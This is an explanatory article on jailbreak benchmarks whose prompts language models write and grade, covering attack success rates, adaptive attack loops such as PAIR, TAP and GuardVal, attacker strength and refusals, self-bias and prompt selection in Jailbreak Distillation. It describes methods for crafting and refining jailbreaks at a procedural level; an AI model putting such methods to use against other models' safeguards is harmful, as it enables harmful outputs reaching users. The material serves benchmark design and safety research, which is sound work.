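# Jailbreak benchmarks written by language models: how the prompts and difficulty levels are made, and whether the scores are valid

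## What is a jailbreak benchmark, and why let a language model write it?

A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test of how often a language model gives harmful answers to requests worded to get past its refusals. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or self-harm. This training works on most plain requests but fails on some disguised ones. The benchmark score can inform release decisions, procurement and regulatory reporting. In recent years, language models have come to write many of the prompts in these tests and, in some benchmarks, to sort them by difficulty.

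### The parts of a test

Each item begins with a seed request, a plain harmful request that a safe model should refuse. A person or a program turns it into a jailbreak prompt, a text written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The tester sends this prompt to the target model, the model being tested, and passes the response to a judge. The judge may be a person, a rule (such as a search for stock phrases of refusal) or another language model, and it decides whether the attack succeeded. In the formal definition in *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the response and the seed request but not the jailbreak prompt, so it assesses whether the response serves the original harmful aim, however the prompt disguised it.

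The main result is the attack success rate (ASR). Take ten seed requests, write one jailbreak prompt for each, and send all ten prompts to a target model. If the judge records three successes, the ASR is 3/10, or 30%. In general, with N prompts and a verdict c of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

ASR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N.

If each seed request then gets a second prompt, two of the ten new prompts might succeed, one of them on a seed request that had already produced a harmful answer. Five of the twenty prompts have now succeeded, which is 25%. Four of the ten seed requests have produced at least one harmful answer, which is 40%. Both figures are called ASR, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) says that anyone publishing a result should state which one they used. They should also state what they counted as "success", which can be anything from the mere absence of a refusal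 to useful help with the harmful task.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use pass/fail proportions of this kind as their main or only metric. These proportions are easy to compute, but a vague answer counts the same as a dangerously complete one.

An ASR also needs a baseline, because models answer some seed requests without any jailbreak. The engineering consortium MLCommons included one when it tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 264 seed requests, both in plain form and as jailbreak prompts (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the jailbreaks added about 7.6 percentage points. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreak prompts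 than to the plain requests. Real robustness could explain this, but so could judging errors, failure to understand the altered prompts, or a habit of refusing whatever looks like a jailbreak.

### Fixed prompts and fresh attacks

The MLCommons benchmark gives every target model the same fixed set of prompts. The alternative is to run a new attack against each model. Typically, an attacker model (the language model that writes or rewrites the jailbreak prompts) tries a prompt, receives the target's response and the judge's verdict, and revises the prompt until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

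Models are easier to compare on a fixed set of prompts. If two models get identical prompts under the same judge, a difference in ASR comes from the models or from chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that with fresh attacks, each model gets different prompts, small changes in the set-up can change the ASR considerably, and the computing effort behind the prompts varies. A leaderboard extract in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), for example, lists three attacks on the same defended model that used, on average, 25 queries, 2,205 queries and 12.8 million queries.

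A fixed set of attacks is also cheaper to reuse. Its maker creates the attacks once, and each later test runs every prompt only once. With fresh attacks, the tester has to bear the full cost of creating them for each new model.

The disadvantage of a fixed set is that its prompts get old and aren't adapted to the model under test, as a real attacker's would be. Chao and colleagues point out that, for models with added defences, prompts carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. A low score on a fixed set may therefore mean that the model is safe, or only that the prompts are old.

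Fresh attacks can still support a comparison if the tester holds the effort constant or measures it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) ran the same automated toolkit under the same conditions against four models, with several hundred thousand prompts in all. Instead of an ASR, it reported the estimated cost of finding one attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked across every domain tested cost $58 to find. The toolkit found no such attack for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost above $14,000. These figures apply to one toolkit in July 2026, and FAR.AI expects a skilled attacker to do better.

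### Human testers and the first automated ones

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and people did the first red teaming of language models. The best-documented early effort is described in Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). For that study, 324 recruited crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant, tried to make it behave badly, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. The resulting public dataset contains 38,961 attacks.

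Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. If all the attacks had been paid at that rate, the wages would have been roughly $58,000 to $74,000, for up to 3,900 hours of work. A large developer can afford that once, but repeating it for each new generation of models is harder to justify. The wages also exclude the cost of designing the task, recruiting workers and caring for those who spend hours on disturbing material. A large crowd doesn't guarantee variety either, since about 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks.

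Earlier in the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), a group mostly at DeepMind, had already tried to automate the writing in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They argued that the expense of human annotators limits the number and diversity of test cases. Their procedure has three steps, which most later systems keep in some form. One language model generates test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. They tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters for offensive language. Half a million generated questions, none written by hand, drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

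Any offensive reply counted as a success, and the questions were not written from a seed request, so they were not yet jailbreak prompts in the present sense. But the experiment already showed the main weakness of automated writing, which is that a model can find one trick and repeat it. When Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for drawing out offensive replies, its most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. A milder setting produced questions about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries. The human questions were more often offensive in themselves (36%, against at most 19% for the generated ones), which led Perez and colleagues to conclude that people and models find different failures.

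### The shared test sets and how they wore out

Over the next two years researchers published many automated attacks and tested nearly every one differently. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could say which attack was strongest. HarmBench offered a common set-up with 510 harmful behaviours as seed requests, 400 in text alone and 110 that involve an image. The researchers used GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote the behaviours by hand, guided by that summary. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. HarmBench was thus a hybrid from the start, combining fixed seed requests with freshly made jailbreak prompts.

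JailbreakBench followed a few weeks later. It has 100 harmful behaviours, 55 of them new and the rest from HarmBench and other older collections. Each behaviour is paired with a harmless request on the same topic, so testers can notice a model that refuses everything. Chao and colleagues also set up a public repository of jailbreak prompts, with the responses and verdicts, so others could repeat the tests exactly.

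Both sets became standard, and both are now dated. Stanford's *HELM Safety* suite, which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues introduced with results for 24 models, includes HarmBench and the Anthropic crowdworkers' attacks among its five tests. The suite sends each HarmBench behaviour to the model directly, without HarmBench's attacks, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, part of a bank of benchmark results. That page marks the text set as saturated after 81 models, and Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page marks the reused human attacks as saturated too. JailbreakBench's data page on the sharing site Hugging Face shows a last update in September 2024 and about 30,000 downloads.

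A benchmark is saturated when models have improved until their scores bunch together near the top and the test no longer tells the best ones apart. Models seldom all reach that point at once. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HarmBench scores from November 2025, where 1 is perfect: 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.40 for Grok-4. HarmBench could show little more about the first two models, but it still separated the developers who had worked hard on refusals from those who had not. These scores are for plain requests, so even 0.98 doesn't show how GPT-5 would handle jailbreak prompts. Saturation is also common well beyond safety benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a study of sixty widely used AI benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation.

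Contamination is the other way a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful. Once prompts are public, they can enter a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model then does well on those prompts without being safer against others. There may be a good reason to train on jailbreak prompts. JailbreakBench states on its website that its published prompts can speed up the safety training of future models, but the same prompts are then used for both training and testing. *GuardNet* (2026) reports what looks like an extreme case of contamination. A small classifier that flags hostile prompts scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on the 200 requests from JailbreakBench, which were new to it. However, the classifier is not a chat model, and JailbreakBench's requests are undisguised, so part of the drop may come from a change in the kind of text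 rather than from memorised answers.

The obvious remedy is to keep the prompts secret. MLCommons withholds its jailbreak prompts for this reason and to prevent misuse. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which rated 26 benchmarks and gave most of them poor marks for longevity, predicts that confidentiality would substantially lengthen their useful lives. However, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test sets. Both can be right, because secrecy keeps prompts out of the training data but does not stop models from getting better at the kind of task the prompts represent.

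Fixed sets therefore need replacing, but there are no established norms for retiring or revising a benchmark, as Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Rigor and Reality*. They interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, and those in industry said they based their own decisions on internal red teaming, user logs and user feedback, not on published sets. The sample is tiny, and most of the developers had worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, but their answers are consistent with the idea that public tests stay in circulation after they have stopped informing anyone's decisions.

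### What a generated benchmark has to get right

The case for having a language model write the prompts is that it can produce thousands in the time a crowd of workers needs for a few dozen, and can write more when the old ones are no longer useful. Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark to be renewed in this way. A benchmark whose prompts a model has both written and graded by difficulty is sound only if it meets three conditions.

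Each prompt must keep the harmful aim of its seed request and make sense. Together, the prompts must cover more than one trick, which the question-writing model of 2022 failed to do.

In a jailbreak benchmark, a difficult prompt is one that is hard for the target model to withstand. More models should therefore fail on the prompts labeled harder than on those labeled easy. A label that the attacker model assigns before any test is only a prediction of this result.

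The verdicts must be right, or at least wrong in ways that do not favour one model over another. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) describes two automatic judges that rated responses from the same two Llama models and gave opposite results on which model was more vulnerable, while human labels showed hardly any difference between the models.

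## How does a language model write the prompts, and how much does the choice of writer matter?

An attacker model can write jailbreak prompts from a safety policy, a list of known strategies, the target model's replies, or what it learned in training on earlier attacks. The source determines which models the prompts are suited to. The attacker model's skill and its willingness to write jailbreaks also affect every score.

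### Writing from a policy

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, began building DiagSafe, a benchmark in Chinese and English, by gathering 204 provisions from public safety guidelines in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere. A language model merged the provisions into 84 labels and drafted a specification for each label, defining the harm and listing forbidden and permitted behaviour. Safety specialists then revised the drafts.

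Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote 2,401 prompts from the specifications and three attributes: the language, whether the prompt is a single message or a conversation, and the form of attack (none, or one of two kinds of jailbreak template). The plain single-message prompts were then rewritten into 1,088 harder ones.

None of these steps uses a target model, so the prompts aren't fitted to a particular model's weaknesses. The maker can also count the prompts for each label and language and fill any gaps. But the prompts cover only what the specifications cover, and Li, Huang and colleagues accept that rare, new or local harms may be missing.

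When prompts are written without using the target model, nobody knows which ones will work until they are tested. The template-based prompts raised the unsafe rate of some models only slightly, and one model, MiniMax-M3, gave fewer unsafe responses to them than to the plain requests. The rewritten prompts raised the unsafe rate of all 11 tested models to between 1.9 and 8.4 times their rate on the first set.

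### Combining strategies with seed requests

In the second design, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) extracted 912 strategies from a public collection of jailbreak prompts, where each strategy is a set of tactics for rewording a request. They applied every strategy to each of 125 seed requests, which gave 114,000 prompts.

They then filtered the prompts with two automatic scores, one for how closely a prompt keeps the meaning of its seed request and one for how harmful its text looks. About a fifth of the prompts passed, or 24,220. The filter didn't use responses from any target model, so a high score only predicts that a prompt will work.

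A full grid allows clean comparisons between strategies, because every strategy is applied to the same seed requests. But each seed request appears 912 times and each strategy 125 times, so the 114,000 prompts hold much less information than the same number of independent prompts would. The grid also includes only strategies that were already in circulation when the collection was compiled.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) also combined every question with every jailbreak template in *JailBench*, a Chinese-language benchmark, but they used model responses to develop the templates. They started with harmful questions from public datasets and had ChatGPT write more for the categories with too few. They also collected templates from earlier research, tried them on a group of models and discarded those that seldom worked. ChatGPT then wrote new templates from the successful examples. From a pool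 of more than 1,000 templates, Liu and colleagues kept the 20 most effective and combined them with 540 questions to make 10,800 prompts.

Across 13 models, the average attack success rate (ASR), counted over prompts, rose from 3.2% on the plain questions to 59.0% on the finished benchmark. The increase depends on just 20 templates and on the models used to choose them. If one of those models is later ranked on the benchmark, it is tested on prompts chosen partly because they worked on it.

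Liu and colleagues cite the benchmark's attack success rate of 73.9% against ChatGPT as evidence of its quality, since the best earlier Chinese benchmark in their comparison reached 53.1%. This shows that the prompts are effective against ChatGPT, but not that they rank other models correctly.

### Revising after the target replies

Two earlier attack methods, PAIR (2023) and its successor TAP, made the loop of trial and revision a standard design. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) notes that the attacker in such a loop sees its earlier prompts, the target's responses and the judge's comments before it writes the next prompt. TAP follows several lines of revision at once and drops the weaker ones.

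Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GuardVal*, divided this work into four roles, all played by the attacker model:

- The Translator turns a safety guideline into a harmful request.
- The Generator builds a scenario around the request.
- The Evaluator reads the target's response and suggests changes.
- The Optimizer compares successive attempts and calls for a bigger change when they become repetitive.

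Each round is one pass through the roles, and the loop ends when the target complies. The loop includes the Optimizer because simple feedback loops tend to get stuck. Gemini failed to jailbreak itself within ten rounds without the Optimizer but succeeded with it.

The target's replies shape each revision, so the final prompt is fitted to that target. This is useful for finding one model's faults, but not for comparing models on a fixed benchmark. If a benchmark's maker runs the loop against model A and keeps only the successful prompts, model A has already failed on every prompt in the set. Comparing it with model B, which has not been through any such search, would be unfair to A.

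*SoK* (2026) reports that prompts written against a well-protected model can fail on that model and still work on weaker ones.

Some loops produce a whole conversation, which is harder to reuse in a fixed set of prompts. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, note that PAIR's target sees only the latest prompt. A successful PAIR prompt therefore works on its own and can go into a fixed set. In their own experiment, the target sees the full conversation, and each of the attacker's messages may respond to the target's last reply, so the messages may not make sense when replayed to another model.

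### Training a model to write attacks

A developer can also train a model to write the prompts, as Perez and colleagues did in 2022 with the question-writing model that came to repeat one trick. Hossain and colleagues trained three open-weight models on their 24,220 filtered prompts, and these models can write a jailbreak prompt from a seed request alone. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,724 examples.

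The training examples, and the reward if there is one, shape what a model trained to write jailbreak prompts produces. After training, generating new prompts takes little compute, but they may repeat old tricks in new words. Panfilov and colleagues add that attackers trained to break one target often do poorly against newer targets.

Contamination can also affect the attacker, when its training data overlaps with the test. Owiredu-Ashley drew the attacker's training examples largely from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AdvBench (an older collection of harmful requests), and took the experiment's harmful aims from the same three sources. The attacker may therefore do better on these aims than on unfamiliar ones.

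### How strong is the attacker?

The model that writes the prompts can matter as much as the target. Zhang, Jin and colleagues had eight models attack one another and averaged three runs for each pair. In the misinformation domain, GPT-4 needed one round to break GPT-3.5, while Vicuna-7b, a small open-weight model, needed 10.3. A tester who stopped after five rounds would have recorded that GPT-3.5 failed against GPT-4 but withstood Vicuna-7b.

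Panfilov and colleagues measured this effect on a much larger scale. They ran four automated attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 22 attackers and 29 targets. Before running the attacks, they retrained the attackers not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of ability.

The researchers tested each pair on 50 seed requests from HarmBench. A seed request counted as a success if a judge that took no part in the attack found a harmful response in any of up to 25 attempts. Each pair's attack success rate (ASR) is the highest that any of the four attacks reached. The researchers measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

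More capable attackers succeeded more often, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between their exam scores and average ASR. More capable targets were harder to break. ASR fell slowly as the target's exam score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and quickly above that.

To describe the pattern, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap δ between an attacker with exam score a and a target with exam score t:

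δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The gap is zero when the two scores are equal and negative when the target is ahead. They then fitted a straight line for each target. The median line is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79.

For an attacker that scores 62% on the exam, the line predicts an ASR of 51% against a target that scores 50%, 31% against a target that also scores 62%, and 7% against a target that scores 82%. The third target is the safest against this attacker, but the 7% doesn't show how safe it would be against a better one.

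If the model that writes a benchmark's prompts stays the same while the target models become more capable, scores will fall even if nobody improves the safety training. A benchmark written by a model from 2025 may make later models look safer than they would be against attackers of their own generation.

Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predict, and the Llama 3 family was harder to break than other models at the same capability gap between attacker and target. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavier safety training. More capable targets may also have had more safety training, and companies seldom publish enough about their training to check. So although the curve predicts attack success rates well, we can't conclude from it that capability itself protects a model.

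The judge inside the loop mattered less than the attacker. For each of two attackers, switching to a better judge hardly changed the share of seed requests for which the attacker found a working jailbreak within 25 attempts. A better judge did help pick the best single prompt, which matters for a benchmark that keeps only one prompt per seed request.

Hagendorff and colleagues found an exception to the rule that capable models attack well. They gave four reasoning models the same 70 harmful requests and nine targets, with ten turns per conversation. Three language models scored the responses for harm from 0 to 5. The table shows the share of requests on which each attacker got a response scored 5.

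| Attacker model | Share of requests with a top-scored response | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 80.8–95.1% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | 77.3–93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 60.0–80.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | 6.9–22.7% |

Qwen3 235B is a large model, so its result is probably not due to a lack of general ability. Hagendorff and colleagues report that it often disclosed its plan to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiment, an older and smaller Qwen model was among the strongest attackers after retraining removed its refusals. General capability may therefore predict attack strength only when the model takes on the attacker's role.

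The ranking of attackers also depends on the measure. Grok 3 Mini had a higher average harm score over the whole conversation than DeepSeek-R1 (2.19 against 1.85), because DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop its attack once it had succeeded.

The choice of writer can affect how often models refuse even the opening message of a conversation. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), six target models refused an average of 11.6% of the openings written by humans, but 27–28% of those written by two Mistral models. The human openings may have been milder, which could explain some of the difference.

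GuardVal builds the strength of the attacker into its safety score. Its Overall Safety Value for a model A is

OSV(A) = [sum over the other models B of (R(B,A) − R(A,B))] / (N − 1),

where R(B,A) is the number of rounds that B needs to break A, and N is the number of models. A model gains by holding out for longer and also by breaking others faster. (The published values are the plain sums, without the division by N − 1, which doesn't change the ranking.)

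This is hard to justify as a measure of safety, because someone choosing a chatbot for the public has little reason to prefer a model that is better at attacking. In the misinformation domain, Vicuna-7b withstood a total of 31.0 rounds and Gemini 30.7, so they defended about equally well. Yet Gemini came fourth with a value of 6.8, and Vicuna-7b came last with −22.2 because it was slow at attacking.

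### Attackers that refuse or lose the thread

A safe model might refuse to write a jailbreak prompt. In preliminary trials, Owiredu-Ashley found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. If the tester counts these refusals as failed attacks, the target model gets credit for resisting attacks it never received.

The size of the error is easy to calculate. Let r be the share of attacks that the attacker refuses to write, and s the success rate of those it does write. Then

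reported ASR = (1 − r) × s.

Counting the attacker model's refusals as failed attacks lowers the reported attack success rate (ASR). If the target complies with 40% of real attacks and the attacker refuses a quarter of its tasks, the reported ASR is 30%. If the attacker refuses 85%, the reported ASR is 6%. Leaving out the refused cases avoids this error, but attackers may well refuse the most harmful seed requests most often, which would make the remaining set milder than the maker planned.

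Training a model to write attacks reduces its refusals but does not always eliminate them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes training one model as both attacker and target. The version built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused 25.27% of its attack-writing tasks, while versions built on Qwen models did not show this behaviour. The Llama model's safety training had carried over into its role as attacker.

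Owiredu-Ashley's specially trained attacker also refused three times in the main experiment, each time in a conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two of these refusals were in the same conversation. Two refusals in a row end a conversation, which then counts as the target resisting the attack. The attacker succeeded in one of five conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro and two of five with Claude Opus 4.6, so the two models' results differ by one conversation. With 15 conversations in all, the experiment is too small to rank the models, but it shows how an attacker's refusals can affect a ranking unnoticed.

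An attacker can also fail without refusing. In early trials with 30 turns, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker began to drop its harmful aim after about 15 turns and adopt the target's polite tone. By the end it was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift and attributes it to the training data, which contained only single prompts. A tester who looked only at the verdicts would conclude that the target withstood 30 turns of pressure, even though the pressure had stopped halfway through.

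A model can lose points on GuardVal's safety score for refusing to help with an attack. Llama2-7b sometimes refused to give feedback as the Evaluator, and Mistral-7b behaved similarly, which made their attacks take longer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this lowered the two models' Overall Safety Values, and that the score doesn't distinguish between inability to attack and refusal.

### Models tested on their own prompts

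A language model that writes a benchmark may favour or penalise itself. The best evidence comes from ordinary tests of ability. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, and then take them. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, and compared this ratio with the one from a human-made test. The models' ratios were higher on their own tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

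Yuan and colleagues traced the advantage to wrong answers in the answer key, the choice of topics, and the style of the wording. The wrong answers accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes and then gets credit for them.

The bias grows if the same model also scores the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts for translation and to score the translations. Each model ranked itself first on its own benchmark. When Claude Opus 4 only wrote the texts, it placed 0.09 of a rank higher than in its peers' rankings. When it also scored the translations, it placed 0.55 of a rank higher. Instructions to vary the topics and styles didn't remove the bias.

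Neither study tested jailbreak prompts, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to them. A jailbreak prompt has no answer key, so the largest cause of bias in the study by Yuan and colleagues has no direct counterpart. The closest equivalent is the judge, which is a reason not to let the attacker model judge as well. The direction of the bias could also change, because a model might recognise its own phrasing and refuse more often, or it might write the kind of prompt it is prone to answer.

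GuardVal's results allow a rough check of how models do on prompts they wrote, because each model also attacked itself. In the published table for misinformation, GPT-4 and Llama2-7b have the same values as targets in seven of eight entries, which looks like a copying error. For the other six targets, a model needed about 2.4 rounds on average to break itself, while the other attackers needed 3.9. If this holds more widely, a model looks less safe on its own prompts, the reverse of what happens in mathematics. But these figures cover only one domain and include some old models. The attacker also plays the Evaluator, so part of the difference may come from how models judge their own responses.

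JailBench shows no obvious effect of this kind. ChatGPT wrote much of the material, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, the version tested, had the third-highest ASR of the 13 models on both the plain questions and the finished benchmark. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT also wrote some of the plain questions. The same question applies to DiagSafe, where a DeepSeek model wrote the prompts and two newer DeepSeek models were among those tested.

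The usual remedy is to use several models as writers. Yuan and colleagues had the models pool their topics, paraphrase one another's questions and check one another's answers, and gave less weight to tests that disagreed with the combined result. The correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. A maker of jailbreak prompts could do much the same, and could also test whether prompts favour one model family when selecting them.

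### Telling a weak writer from a safe target

A low ASR can mean that the target is robust, that the attacker is weak, or that the attacker refused to write the prompts. The tester can't tell which from one attacker's score against one target, and needs to vary both.

In the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, Qwen3 235B rarely succeeded as an attacker against any of the nine targets. Other attackers broke most of those targets on many of the same requests, so Qwen3 235B's low score reflects a weak attacker. Claude 4 Sonnet, as a target, gave top-scored responses to only 2.9% of the requests across all four attackers. The same attackers drew such responses from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the requests, so they were capable, and Claude 4 Sonnet's low score is good evidence that it could resist these particular attackers.

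If Hagendorff and colleagues had used only Qwen3 235B as the writer, all nine targets would have looked fairly safe. The makers of a benchmark with a single writer can partly check whether targets look safe only because the writer is weak, by including a target that is known to be weak. If the prompts fail even against that target, the problem is probably the writer. The makers should also publish how often the writer refuses and read a sample of the prompts to see whether they still serve the harmful aim.

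## How is a pool of generated prompts turned into a fixed benchmark?

An attacker model can write far more prompts than a benchmark needs, and many don't work, so the benchmark's maker has to decide which to keep. In Jailbreak Distillation, Zhang and colleagues ran published attacks against a few small models, kept prompts that succeeded, and used them to test other models. They also compared several rules for choosing the prompts, which shows how much the choice of prompts alone can change a benchmark's scores.

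### From 200 seed requests to 500 prompts

The seed requests were 200 text behaviours from HarmBench. The development models, which help to build the benchmark and stay out of the main tests, were four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The work had four steps:

1. The researchers ran four attack methods, TAP among them, against each development model for each seed request, and put all the resulting prompts into one pool. Mixtral 8x7B wrote prompts for all four methods, and GPT-4 and Gemma 7B each wrote more for one of them.
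2. They tried the prompts in the pool on all four development models, and a judge recorded which models each prompt broke. A prompt written against Gemma 2 could therefore earn credit for breaking Llama 3.1 as well.
3. They applied a selection rule to these verdicts and kept 500 prompts.
4. They sent the 500 prompts to ten evaluation models that had no part in the earlier steps. These included GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and a Llama 3 model with a built-in defence against jailbreaks.

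The procedure assumes that prompts which break several development models will also break models the maker has never tried, and the results support this. Prompts chosen for their success broke every model in a wider group of 13 evaluation models more than 60% of the time. Ten of the 13 failed more often than the development models did on average, though Llama 2, a very cautious model, lowers that average. The prompts also worked better on the evaluation models as the researchers added development models and attack methods.

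### Four measures of a benchmark's quality

Zhang and colleagues judge a finished benchmark by four numbers. Effectiveness is the average attack success rate (ASR), counted over prompts, of the m evaluation models:

Effectiveness = [ASR(M₁) + … + ASR(Mₘ)] / m.

Separability is the share of model pairs whose ASRs differ clearly. For each model, the tester draws 500 prompts at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and computes the ASR. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the model's confidence interval. Then

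Separability = (number of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap) / [m(m − 1) / 2].

Ten models make 45 pairs, so a single pair changes separability by 2.2 percentage points.

The other two measures concern the variety of harms. If G is the number of seed requests,

Coverage = (seed requests with at least one prompt in the benchmark) / G,

Versatility = average over the models of (seed requests with at least one successful prompt) / G.

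Versatility can't exceed coverage, because a seed request without a prompt can't produce a success. Effectiveness counts prompts, while versatility counts seed requests.

Effectiveness is an odd measure of quality, since it depends on the tested models as much as on the prompts. If developers made all ten models safer, effectiveness would fall even though the prompts hadn't changed. Zhang and colleagues want effectiveness to be high because a benchmark that few models fail reveals few weaknesses.

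### The selection rules on a small example

Suppose the pool holds six prompts for three seed requests, A, B and C, and the benchmark's maker has tried them on three development models, X, Y and Z. In the table, 1 means the prompt jailbroke the model.

| Prompt | Seed request | X | Y | Z | Models broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A2 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
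| B2 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B3 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C1 | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The benchmark has room for four prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways to choose them:

- **Random selection** ignores the verdicts and serves as the baseline.
- **Rank by success** takes the prompts that broke the most models: B1, B2, A1 and B3. Seed request C drops out.
- **Best per goal** goes through the seed requests in turn and takes the best prompt for each, here A1, B1 and C1. It then returns to A and looks for a prompt that breaks a model not yet broken on A. A2 breaks Z, so A2 gets the last place.
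- **Combined selection** also starts with the best prompt for each seed request, then fills the remaining places by overall success. The fourth prompt is B2.

The next table scores these choices on the three development models. The figures for random selection are averages over all possible draws.

| Rule | Effectiveness | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 62% | 87% |
| Rank by success | 83% | 56% | 67% |
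| Best per goal | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| Combined | 75% | 67% | 100% |

Best-per-goal selection is less effective than random selection here only because the small pool forces it to include weak prompts like A2 and C1. The real pool had many candidates for each seed request.

### What selection did to the scores

These are the published results for single prompts (as opposed to whole conversations) on the ten evaluation models:

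| Rule | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
| Rank by success | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Best per goal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 100% |

Rank-by-success selection raised effectiveness by almost 29 points over random selection, but it left 45 of the 200 seed requests without a prompt. So although far more of the prompts succeeded, the share of seed requests on which a model failed at least once hardly changed. Best-per-goal selection was less effective per prompt but exposed a weakness on many more seed requests.

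For comparison, the plain HarmBench requests had an effectiveness of 18.4%. The best single attack method reached 69.9% without any selection, so best-per-goal selection added only about three points to that. Rank-by-success selection added twelve, and its 500 prompts came fairly evenly from all four methods, so the gain didn't come from favouring one.

### Why the most successful prompts separate models poorly

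A prompt tells two models apart only if one of them fails on it and the other doesn't. If k of m models fail on a prompt, it separates

k × (m − k)

pairs. With ten models, a prompt that breaks five of them separates 25 of the 45 pairs. A prompt that breaks nine separates nine pairs, all of which involve the one model that withstood it. A prompt that breaks all ten separates none. In the small example, C1 is the only prompt that distinguishes X from Y, and rank by success discards it. Both models then fail on all four remaining prompts.

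The same thing happened on a larger scale in the experiment. Under rank by success, the Llama 3 model with the built-in defence had an ASR of 7.0%. The average over all ten models was 81.8%, so the other nine must have averaged about 90%, which leaves little room for differences between them. Llama 3.1 70B scored 93.8% and Gemma 2 27B scored 90.2%, but with 500 prompts their intervals overlap, at roughly 92–96% and 88–93%. Random selection clearly separated 39 of the 45 pairs of models, while rank by success separated only 32.

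Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that the maker can control by choosing the rule. Their results for whole conversations fit this description less well. Combined selection had both the highest effectiveness (78.1%) and the highest separability (80.0%), while best per goal, which they designed to improve separability, had the lowest (62.2%, against 68.9% for random selection). A very high ASR limits separability, but below that level the choice of rule has no predictable effect. Item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of prompts and the safety of models together, is a more direct way to find prompts that separate models well.

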